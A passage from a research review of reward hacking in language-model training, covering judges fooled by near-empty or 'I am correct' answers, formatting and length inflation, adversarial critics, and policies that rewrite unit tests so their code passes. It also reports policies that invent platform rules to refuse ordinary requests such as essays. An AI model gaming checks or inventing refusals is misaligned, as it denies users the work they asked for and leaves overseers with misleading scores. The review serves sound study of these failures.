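A reliable judge is still limited by the criteria it applies. In one medical study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge graded responses against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that responses did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training, but it did not rise with a strong judge. Even so, judges that did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

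### Judges that reason before they score

Reasoning judges are now common, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they hold up better in training. The tasks were general instructions such as writing an essay, and the judges had no reference answer, so the results apply only partly to judges that have one.

To measure exploitation, Liu and colleagues treated the scores of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, from about 164,000 examples. Non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces to write a trace before scoring. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies on the small judges'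 scores for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak before it. Giving the 14B judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt did not prevent the fall either.

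With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, both scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues read about a hundred responses from one of these policies and found the same trick throughout. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, saying that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

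In an example from Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave the maximum score of 9 to text crafted to earn a high score, even though its prompt told it to give such text a very low one. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, without success.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, this 8B Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and behind only o3 (92.4%), but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the technical prompts, about the same as o3. This second policy invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

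So the reasoning judges' apparent success came largely from an exploit that also fooled gpt-oss-120b, their supposed gold standard. A likely reason is that the small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. An 8B reasoning judge that had not learned from that reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as the 4B one that had (86.0 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained with the 8B judge got high scores from it and low ones from gpt-oss-120b.

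A reference answer should make a made-up refusal easier to reject, since the refusal matches nothing in it. But a judge with the reference can still accept a response that only claims to be correct. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, one judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had the reference in its prompt, yet on 90% of problems it accepted a response that merely stated it was correct and could be proved.

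### Judges released in 2026

Most of the judges in these tests are from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues also tested two open models from 2026, which were given the reference but not the question.

- Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single punctuation mark as the answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems. It accepted none of the other 13 test responses on more than 3.2%.
- Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 on more than 1.5%.

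Broad leniency towards near-empty responses has shrunk to one serious gap in Qwen3.6 and almost nothing in Qwen3.8. A policy that finds the gap in Qwen3.6 can still exploit it, but no exploitation occurred in the run whose starting policy hardly ever wrote that punctuation mark. Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against Qwen3.8 because they calculated that exploiting it would earn almost no reward.

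Finding a gap in the judge can be harder for the policy than exploiting it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untrained policy resembled any of the exploits, so they had to teach it the exploits before reinforcement learning. Without that teaching, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run found its phrase without such help. It was a pretrained model without instruction training, and may have produced bare headings more often.

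*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) reports that similar attacks worked poorly on five judges that checked whether a simulated break-in had succeeded. The attacks changed the verdict in at most 20% of cases, and never changed it for three of the judges. They always fooled a fixed rule in the same system that looked for a marker in the output.

A low false positive rate on a fixed list of responses is only a lower limit on how often a judge can be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe a search that used judges' output probabilities to find tokens that fooled them. The search raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, although a policy in training would not search so directly.

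No one seems to have published tests of the strongest closed models of 2026 as judges given a reference answer. Lyu and colleagues used only judges that could run on the same GPU as the training. Their audits of the judges took only about 12 hours on one small GPU.

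## Why do answers grow longer and more formatted?

Some policies learn to write almost nothing because their judge accepts it. Others write increasingly long answers with more headings, bullet points and bold text.

### How a small preference spreads

This drift requires a scorer that gives slightly higher scores to answers with more of some feature, such as length. The policy must also be able to change that feature easily. Adding a heading takes a few tokens, whereas getting a fact right takes knowledge the policy may not have. Finally, the responses sampled for a prompt must differ in the feature, because GRPO learns only from differences within that group.

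*Cliff* (2026), which proposes a reward for partly correct reasoning, works out when GRPO makes responses longer. A response of $\ell$ tokens contains $\ell-1$ decisions to continue and one decision to stop, and all of them receive the same advantage $A$. Adding up the push to continue and subtracting the push to stop, over a group of $N$ responses, gives

$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\ell_i = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{rewarded}}-L_{\text{unrewarded}})$$

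The second form applies when rewards are 0 or 1. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and each $L$ is an average length. Responses tend to grow when the rewarded ones are longer. *Cliff* assumes a checker that is always right, so longer responses earn more reward on average only if they are more often correct. A judge that accepts long wrong answers slightly more often than short wrong ones also tends to make responses longer, but with no gain in correctness.

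For graded rewards, the sum of each answer's GRPO advantage times its length equals $N$ times the correlation between reward and length, times the standard deviation of the lengths. GRPO's normalization removes the size of the judge's preference, so a slight preference for length can lengthen answers as fast as a strong one.

A feature that the reward favours can stay rare for a long time and then seem to appear suddenly. Suppose one response in 10,000 has the feature, and each training step raises its odds by 2%. The feature appears in fewer than 10% of responses for about 350 steps, then reaches 95% within another 260.

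The training algorithm may also add some length. *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains that GRPO in effect divides one reward among all the tokens of a response, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. In a sample of only 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212.

### A jump at step 400

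*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a model that learned to exploit a judge through formatting. The model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. This was one of 16 runs, which paired each of four base models with each of four reward mixtures. GPT-4o graded each answer against the reference, using a long prompt that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

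SimpleQA was not in the training data, but GPT-4o also graded the model's answers to it. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted around 5% of these answers, but within a few hundred more steps it accepted about 95%. Acceptance on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95% over the same period. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

At the end of training, Jinyan Su examined the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. Only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer or its main words, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. The judge accepted 47 answers (31.3%), and 40 of those (85%) lacked the reference. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of answers, and 16.0% of all answers contained the reference. The post does not explain why the training curve reached 95% when the SimpleQA sample gave 31.3%.

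Random grading errors cannot explain the result. Jinyan Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five more times, and it accepted 32–34% of them each time. Across both test sets, 95–97% of answers got the same grade in all five rounds.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the accepted answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The accepted answers also had more bold text and lists, and they were much longer.

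Jinyan Su tested whether style alone could lead the judge to accept an answer. Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their claims, then graded them again. A second version used GPT-5 for the rewriting. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted. The mixed-reward model was trained on HotpotQA, mathematics and unanswerable questions.

| Model | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
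|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

When GPT-4o reformatted the answers, the other models gained 7 to 13 points, while the exploiting model lost 4 points on HotpotQA. Jinyan Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers in general, and that the exploiting model had already gained all it could from this preference. The second conclusion is less well supported, because the exploiting model gained 10 points from reformatting on SimpleQA, nearly as much as the others, and its loss on HotpotQA amounts to six answers out of 150.

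The test is also valid only if the rewriting did not change the content. GPT-4o and GPT-5 know many of the answers and may have corrected some mistakes while adding headings. Counting how many answers contained the reference after reformatting would show whether this happened.

This case doesn't show how common the problem is, because only 12 of the 16 runs used GPT-4o's grades on HotpotQA, and only one of those went wrong. Jinyan Su then replaced the judge's prompt with a five-line prompt for checking whether two answers mean the same thing, and has seen no exploitation since. But the post doesn't include the number of later runs. If the old prompt failed in one run out of 12, it would take about 35 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the new one had helped.

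Word matching is also a rough measure of correctness, as the overlap rewards showed. But it would have to miss many correct answers to explain the 40 accepted answers that don't contain the reference. Reading those 40 would show whether they are correct.

### Adding a format preference on purpose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge with a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on one judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as a particular output format. They measured quality by the first judge's score alone.

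On instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the format bonus at about step 301. Its strict score on a separate instruction-following benchmark ended at 27.3, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. The policy never exploited the bonus on medical conversations, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the format was too rare there for the policy to find in the time available.

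The policy exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, the bonus for specific words took effect at step 116, the format bonus at step 301 and the self-praise bonus at step 478. Early in training, the specific words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared much less often in good answers than in bad ones. A policy may therefore easily discover that it can exploit headings, because careful answers to complicated questions often have them anyway.

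How easily the model could produce a feature also mattered. When asked directly, the model produced the required format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The format also spread more slowly, with its share rising from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

### Length under human preferences and rubrics

Researchers had studied answer length for years before judges given reference answers became common. In 2023, chatbot training usually relied on a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models this way on three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on web questions, from 59 to 94 in conversations, and from 203 to 257 on technical questions.

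Singhal and colleagues then compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. In this comparison, 2% of the gain in reward remained on the web questions, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions, where answers had little room to grow. They also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, which peaked at a target length. On the web questions, simulated human raters preferred the resulting answers to the model's answers from before training 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the reward model. The researchers caution that the simulated raters may themselves favour longer answers.

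Rubrics can create the same pressure even if the judge applies them correctly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in the medical study that Gupta and Joshi cite, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% was for penalizing errors or unwanted content.

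Judges who did not see the rubric rated the answers from 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. When answers to the same question grew longer, they usually met more of the "contains" criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but not more of the other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish the cause.

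*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the incentive, also from medical questions. Its rubric reward adds up points for separate criteria. Before training, mentioning one more specific item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training, answers were four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

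Longer answers are not always worse. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to chat questions grew longer when the training prompts were more open-ended and a reward model did the scoring. But these models still won more comparisons after a correction for length and formatting, 77.0% against 62.8% for a model trained on mathematics with a checker. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training shortened the average answer to health questions from 683 tokens to 364.

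Format can drift along with length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that policies trained on rubrics eventually wrote template-like answers with little variety. Randomly leaving out about 30% or 50% of the criteria during training preserved more variety without lowering peak scores. A fixed template is less useful to a policy when any criterion may be missing.

### When length drifts downwards

The formula for length pressure also applies to the reasoning traces that shrank under likelihood rewards, since longer traces tended to score lower. But a likelihood reward acts on the trace, while a judge usually scores the answer, where extra text can raise the score.

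The type of reward doesn't fully determine whether responses grow or shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing when the reward depended on the outcome, and grew without limit under rubric rewards with no length penalty. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), responses became much shorter when a classifier supplied the reward, and penalizing very short responses raised the best validation accuracy by 4.7%.

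### What length controls cost

The simplest control is a cap on the number of tokens, but the scorer must treat text that reaches the cap as a failure. *CoRe* (2026) trained a model to rewrite queries for a video search engine. The reward considered only the text below the cap, so a rewrite was not penalized for running past it. Within the cap, the policy hedged by adding clauses to cover several things the user might have meant. *CoRe* addressed this by adding one penalty for length and another for reaching the cap. *Cliff* likewise gives no credit for reasoning that the cap cuts off.

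Caps can also cut off useful reasoning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to control answer length on math problems, using a program to check the answers. Each cell shows the score, then the average number of tokens.

| Control | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 / 12,885 | 87.2 / 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 / 3,419 | 86.5 / 1,438 |
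| Fixed limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 / 6,684 | 87.6 / 2,918 |
| Penalty subtracted from correct answers | 41.3 / 10,412 | 60.5 / 1,265 |
| Reward multiplied by a length factor | 44.0 / 8,760 | 88.7 / 2,405 |

The 4,000-token limit cost little on MATH but more than eight points on the harder AIME problems. The best method multiplies the reward $R$ by a factor that falls with length relative to the group's average $\bar\ell$:

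$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoids a problem with subtracting a length penalty. If every response in a group is wrong, a subtracted penalty makes their rewards differ only by length, so GRPO favors the shortest wrong answer. With multiplication, they all earn zero. This protection would be weaker if the judge gave wrong answers partial credit, because their rewards would again differ by length.

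Singhal and colleagues excluded long responses from training, with mixed results. On the web questions, this cut the average response from 230 to 127 tokens with little loss in preference, but on the other two datasets, training failed to raise the reward. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked only on the conversations, where raters preferred the resulting responses to those from ordinary training 44% of the time.

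A penalty that shortens answers can make a model worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one feature moves the training pressure onto related ones. A length penalty might similarly have failed to stop Jinyan Su's model from using headings.

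Shortening answers also doesn't remove the incentive that made them long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the response limit, and answers became 42% shorter. The shorter answers scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the longer answers and 54.1 before training. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, raised the score to 34.9 without changing the criteria's wording.

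Penalties on the reasoning trace have a different drawback. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reduced the reward for traces longer than 8,000 tokens, down to zero at 16,000. The score on its main benchmark fell from 24.6 to 20.9, which the paper attributes to tasks that need many steps.

The length of a reference answer can serve as a target. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) penalizes responses whose length falls outside a set range around the reference's, with a heavier penalty for short responses than for long ones. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) compares the number of emotion words in the response with the number in the reference, because its word-matching reward had encouraged the model to list more and more emotions. Both methods assume that the reference is about the right length, so padded references would encourage padded answers.

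Evaluators can also correct scores for length afterwards. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, subtracts points for each character over 2,000. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment as

$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000)$$

with $c=2.94\times10^{-5}$, so 1,000 extra characters cost about 3 points out of 100. On a harder set of questions, the report uses a larger $c$ of $7.84\times10^{-5}$. KMed-31B's answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, which cost it about 16 points.

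Correcting scores for length can encourage a model to leave out important information. *MDIA* (2026), a system of several AI agents for medical questions, scored worst, at 0.47, on answers under 2,000 characters because they omitted key content. Its answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters scored 0.71. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated a length correction by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers, then applied it to ten models. Asking for more detail changes what an answer covers as well as its length, so the paper treats the adjusted scores as a sensitivity check that does not remove the influence of length.

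## Can a policy fool a critic trained to tell it from the expert?

Yes, mainly when the critic has stopped training or no longer detects a trick it used to detect. A critic that keeps training alongside the policy is harder to exploit than a fixed judge, because once a trick becomes common in the policy's answers, the critic can use it to tell them from the expert's. But the critic's only standard is the expert's data, so it can reward the faults in that data.

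### An imitation game with a tie

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from expert behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is close to optimal. Generative adversarial imitation learning, introduced in 2016, adapts this idea by training a learner against a discriminator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the discriminator learns to classify behaviour as the expert's or the learner's. The learner earns more reward the more strongly the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

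Cai and colleagues apply this idea to reasoning in a method called RARO. Their critic is a language model that writes its own reasoning before giving a verdict. It sees the policy's answer but not the trace. In an earlier version, the critic looked at one answer at a time and labelled it "expert" or "policy". Once the policy matched the expert, this critic could only guess, so the policy's rewards would become random.

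RARO's comparison of two answers, with its option of a tie, avoids this. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{picks expert}]+\tau_c\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}],\qquad R_{\text{policy}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{picks policy}]+\tau_p\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

In the mathematics experiments, a tie gave the critic a reward of $\tau_c=0.55$ and the policy a reward of $\tau_p=0.6$. A critic that guesses right with probability $c$ gets $c$ on average, so it should guess only when $c$ is above 0.55. If the critic judges its own confidence well, the policy gets less than 0.45 on average when the critic guesses, compared with 0.6 for a tie. The policy then does best by writing answers that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's. It can get a higher reward only if the critic is confident and wrong.

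### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of questions and their expert answers. The policy writes 16 responses to each question. The critic compares each response with the expert's answer, and the result sets the policy's reward.

The critic then trains on its own examples. Half are pairs of answers from the current step, and half come from a replay buffer of pairs from all earlier steps. The critic judges each pair and receives its reward.

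A single GRPO update then trains on both sets of outputs, because one model is both the policy and the critic. On DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 math problems, the critic's outputs had eight times the weight of the policy's. The update includes a KL penalty, which the method's derivation relies on. Cai and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the spread of rewards because they found it introduced bias.

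### What a perfect critic would reward

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive the score that an ideal critic would give. Their critic scores one response at a time and learns to score the expert's response above the policy's. Let $e(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the expert writes response $y$, and $q(y\mid x)$ its probability among the policy responses used to train the critic. The best possible score is then

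$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{e(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. So the critic rewards whatever is more common in the expert's answers than in the policy's, whether that is a sound argument or a favourite phrase.

Suppose experts use headings in 20% of answers and the policy uses them in 10%. Based on this feature alone, an answer with headings scores $\log(0.2/0.1)=0.69$ and one without scores $\log(0.8/0.9)=-0.12$, so the policy learns to use headings more often. When it reaches 20%, both scores are zero. If it overshoots to 60%, an answer with headings scores −1.10 and one without scores 0.69. GPT-4o, by contrast, favored structured answers to the same degree however often the policy used headings.

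The critic has to keep learning to correct the policy's exploits. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen critic with one that trained alongside the policy, using GPT-5-Chat's responses as the expert answers. With the frozen critic, the policy began exploiting the reward after about 300 steps, and its responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. With the critic that kept learning, they saw no such change over thousands of steps. But they chose which version of each model to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length, so some drift may not show in the reported scores.

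### Results where a checker exists

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown and DeepMath, where a program can check the answers, and on poetry. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for Countdown, and the expert poems came from a human-written collection. The poetry column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model (%) | DeepMath, 7B model (%) | Poetry wins, 7B model (%) |
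|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR (true checker) | 57.7 | 66.2 | not possible |

RARO came within 3.3 points of the true checker on Countdown but was 8.7 points behind on DeepMath. Countdown is easier for a critic because checking a proposed sum takes far less work than finding one. On DeepMath, checking an answer can mean solving the problem.

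The likelihood reward's 2.2% is a poor guide to how well such rewards work in general. Many different expressions can make 24, but a likelihood reward gives credit only for the expert's. Cai and colleagues also tried two versions of the reward and reported the better one. One version gave the same minimum reward to every trace after which the expert's answer had a log-probability below −10. A 100-token poem would need an average token probability above 0.9 to earn more than that minimum.

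There is good evidence that the critic learned something about correctness. Cai and colleagues had the trained policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to choose a winner in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.6% for the 1.5B model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the 7B model. All 16 answers came from the same policy, so a critic that could only distinguish the expert's style from the policy's would be of little use for choosing among them.

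### How the critic collapses into ties

To see which parts of RARO mattered, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained the 1.5B model on DeepMath again.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |
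| Untrained model | 29.6 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, estimated by resampling the 635 test problems, so the two smallest drops could be noise. Cai and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation score for each version, so the table understates how badly some runs ended.

Without the replay buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually answered "tie" to everything. Cai and colleagues think the policy was cycling through tricks, returning to each one after the critic had forgotten it. The reward curves fit this explanation, but a critic unstable for another reason could produce similar curves. The critic also ended up always answering "tie" when it did not produce its own reasoning.

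A tie is a safe response for the critic, like "I don't know" in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. It always earns 0.55, which is more than the critic gets from guessing once its guesses are right less than 55% of the time. If every verdict is a tie, every answer from the policy earns 0.6, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. The policy's average reward might not reveal the problem. In the full method, the critic chose a tie about 70% of the time, which puts the policy's average reward between 0.42 and 0.72, a range that includes 0.6.

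That rate also shows the critic was lenient. The policy answered only 41% of the test problems correctly, so many of the ties must have gone to wrong answers.

### Poetry has no checker

On poetry, the rewards of the 7B policy and its critic oscillated throughout training. The validation score also oscillated but rose overall. Cai and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of the oscillation reflects real ambiguity, since poems in different styles can be equally good, and how much is harmful instability. The tie reward may also have contributed. For poetry, the critic received only 0.5 for calling a tie, the same as the average reward for a random guess, so even a slight, temporary clue made guessing better than calling a tie.

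The 25% win rate can't rule out exploitation, because GPT-5 graded the poems. The policy is less likely to have exploited GPT-5's preferences because GPT-5 did not supply the training reward. But GPT-5 scored the validation poems used to choose the final checkpoint, and an exploit learned from one judge can also work on another, as the refusal trick described earlier showed. A blind comparison by poets or experienced readers would be a better test.

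### Remembering old tricks

Ma and colleagues argue for keeping old responses in the critic's training data. In their example, a policy stops making false claims and starts refusing to answer. If the critic trains only on the latest responses, its training data contains refusals but no false claims. Nothing in training then keeps its score for false claims low, so the policy can increase its reward by making them again.

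They tested the idea with Ye and colleagues' method on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one version, the critic trained only on new comparisons. In the other, half of each of the critic's batches came from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, with the total number of comparisons kept the same. The policy always trained on new responses.

The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points out of 100, depending on the model and the judge. Scores rose in all 24 combinations of model, judge and test set, although Ma and colleagues note that these are not 24 independent results. The judges were three language models, so the gain could partly reflect their biases.

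Ma and colleagues also measured how often the critic scored the expert's response above the policy's, just before each of 748 updates. In one pair of runs, this accuracy averaged around 90% both with and without the pool, but it fell below 50% six times without the pool and once with it.

It is still unclear how far back the critic's memory should go. Ma and colleagues' pool covers only about 16 steps, so a policy that returned to a trick after 50 steps could still fool a critic that had forgotten it. RARO keeps every past pair, which protects against longer cycles, but recent tricks make up a shrinking share of its buffer. To compensate, RARO takes half of the critic's examples from the buffer and the other half from the current step.

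A replay buffer doesn't solve every problem with the critic's scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) warns that when a critic gives all the responses in a group nearly equal scores, a little noise can change their order, and GRPO's normalization would then magnify the effect.

### Adding a critic to a checker that can be cheated

A learned critic can also be used alongside a checker. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, propose a method called VARL for tasks where a program gives a reward but misses part of what matters. The reward is

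$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{passes the check}]\cdot D$$

where $D$ is the critic's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. An answer has to pass the check and look like an expert's.

They tested VARL on a task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model receives one file with a Countdown puzzle and another with the test for the solution. It returns both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept anything. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them.

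Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on these demonstrations and then trained it further in several ways. They measured cheating as the gap between the pass rates on the returned test and on the original.

| Training | Cheating | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the demonstrations | little | about 20% |
| SFT, then critic reward alone | little | little improvement |
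| SFT, then RLVR with the editable test | over 96% | under 4% |
| SFT, then VARL | 1% | about 60% |

The RLVR result held at all three KL penalty strengths that Damani and colleagues tried, including zero. VARL came close to the accuracy of a model trained with the original test. During VARL training, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. They suggest that once cheating became common, the critic learned to recognize it as the policy's work.

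On this task, Damani and colleagues multiplied the two rewards, so a cheating answer earned almost nothing once the critic detected it. When they added the rewards instead, the answer kept its reward for passing the test even after detection. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) similarly combines a task reward with a learned critic, which penalizes music that scores well but sounds unrealistic.

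The measurement may miss some cheating. The original test checks the model's solution file, and if it also reads the target number from that file, a policy that changed the target would count as correct. The same Qwen model cheated this way when Khalifa and colleagues trained it with RLVR and no demonstrations.

### What the critic looks at

VARL's critic is a classifier that scores an answer without writing any reasoning. On a bug-fixing task, training with this critic alone taught the policy to make small edits like a human programmer's but did not raise the share of bugs fixed. This supports the earlier warning that a critic trained to identify the author may learn only style. RARO's critic reasons about the two answers side by side, which probably helps explain why RARO could improve accuracy without a checker.

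In story writing, the critic relied heavily on length when it read whole stories, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues made training more stable by having another language model summarize each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and showing the critic only the summary.

With the summaries, the policy's stories beat human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training. A policy trained only on a judge's preferences won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. The critic limited this kind of drift because it could easily recognize an overused tone.

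### What flawed demonstrations teach

If some experts cheat, a perfect critic will treat cheating as partly expert behaviour. For VARL, the ideal critic's probability is $D=e/(e+q)$. Suppose the critic notices only whether an answer cheats, 10% of the demonstrations do, and a share $k$ of the policy's passing answers do. Then

$$D_{\text{cheat}}=\frac{0.1}{0.1+k},\qquad D_{\text{honest}}=\frac{0.9}{0.9+(1-k)}$$

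If 90% of the policy's passing answers cheat, a cheating answer earns 0.1 and an honest one that passes earns 0.9. But cheating always passes, while an honest attempt passes perhaps 60% of the time. The two strategies therefore earn the same average reward when $k$, the share of passing answers that cheat, is about 0.21. With an ideal critic of this kind, cheating would settle at about that level.

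The policy in the experiment cheated much less than this. One possible reason is that it seldom cheated after the early spike, so reinforcement learning had little to amplify. The policy may also have cheated differently from o4-mini, so the critic could reject the policy's cheating without rejecting o4-mini's. Damani and colleagues did not vary the share of cheating demonstrations, and they caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking. If most of the demonstrations cheated, the critic would favour cheating.

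Flawed demonstrations can also do harm before any critic is involved. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which the filter could not detect. After SFT on this data, the models almost never cheated. But once RLVR with the editable test began, two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training, although neither had learned to cheat under RLVR alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same training stayed near zero.

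The demonstrations affected how the models cheated as well as how often. The 7B model that had seen cheating demonstrations rewrote the test, whereas the 3B model that learned without such demonstrations changed the target number.

Khalifa and colleagues also fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and set the share that cheated to 5%, 10% or 20%. Cheating started earlier when the share was higher. When they removed all the cheating examples from the original data before SFT, the 7B model hardly cheated during RLVR and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of the remedies they tried. Filtering works well when a trustworthy check can run once over a fixed set of demonstrations. It is much harder for legal opinions or medical advice, where the experts' errors may be as difficult to find as the policy's.

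This RLVR result doesn't show that the flawed demonstrations caused the cheating in Damani and colleagues' experiment, because the 3B Qwen model they used had learned to cheat under RLVR without any demonstrations in Khalifa and colleagues' runs.

### A critic that has to prove its point

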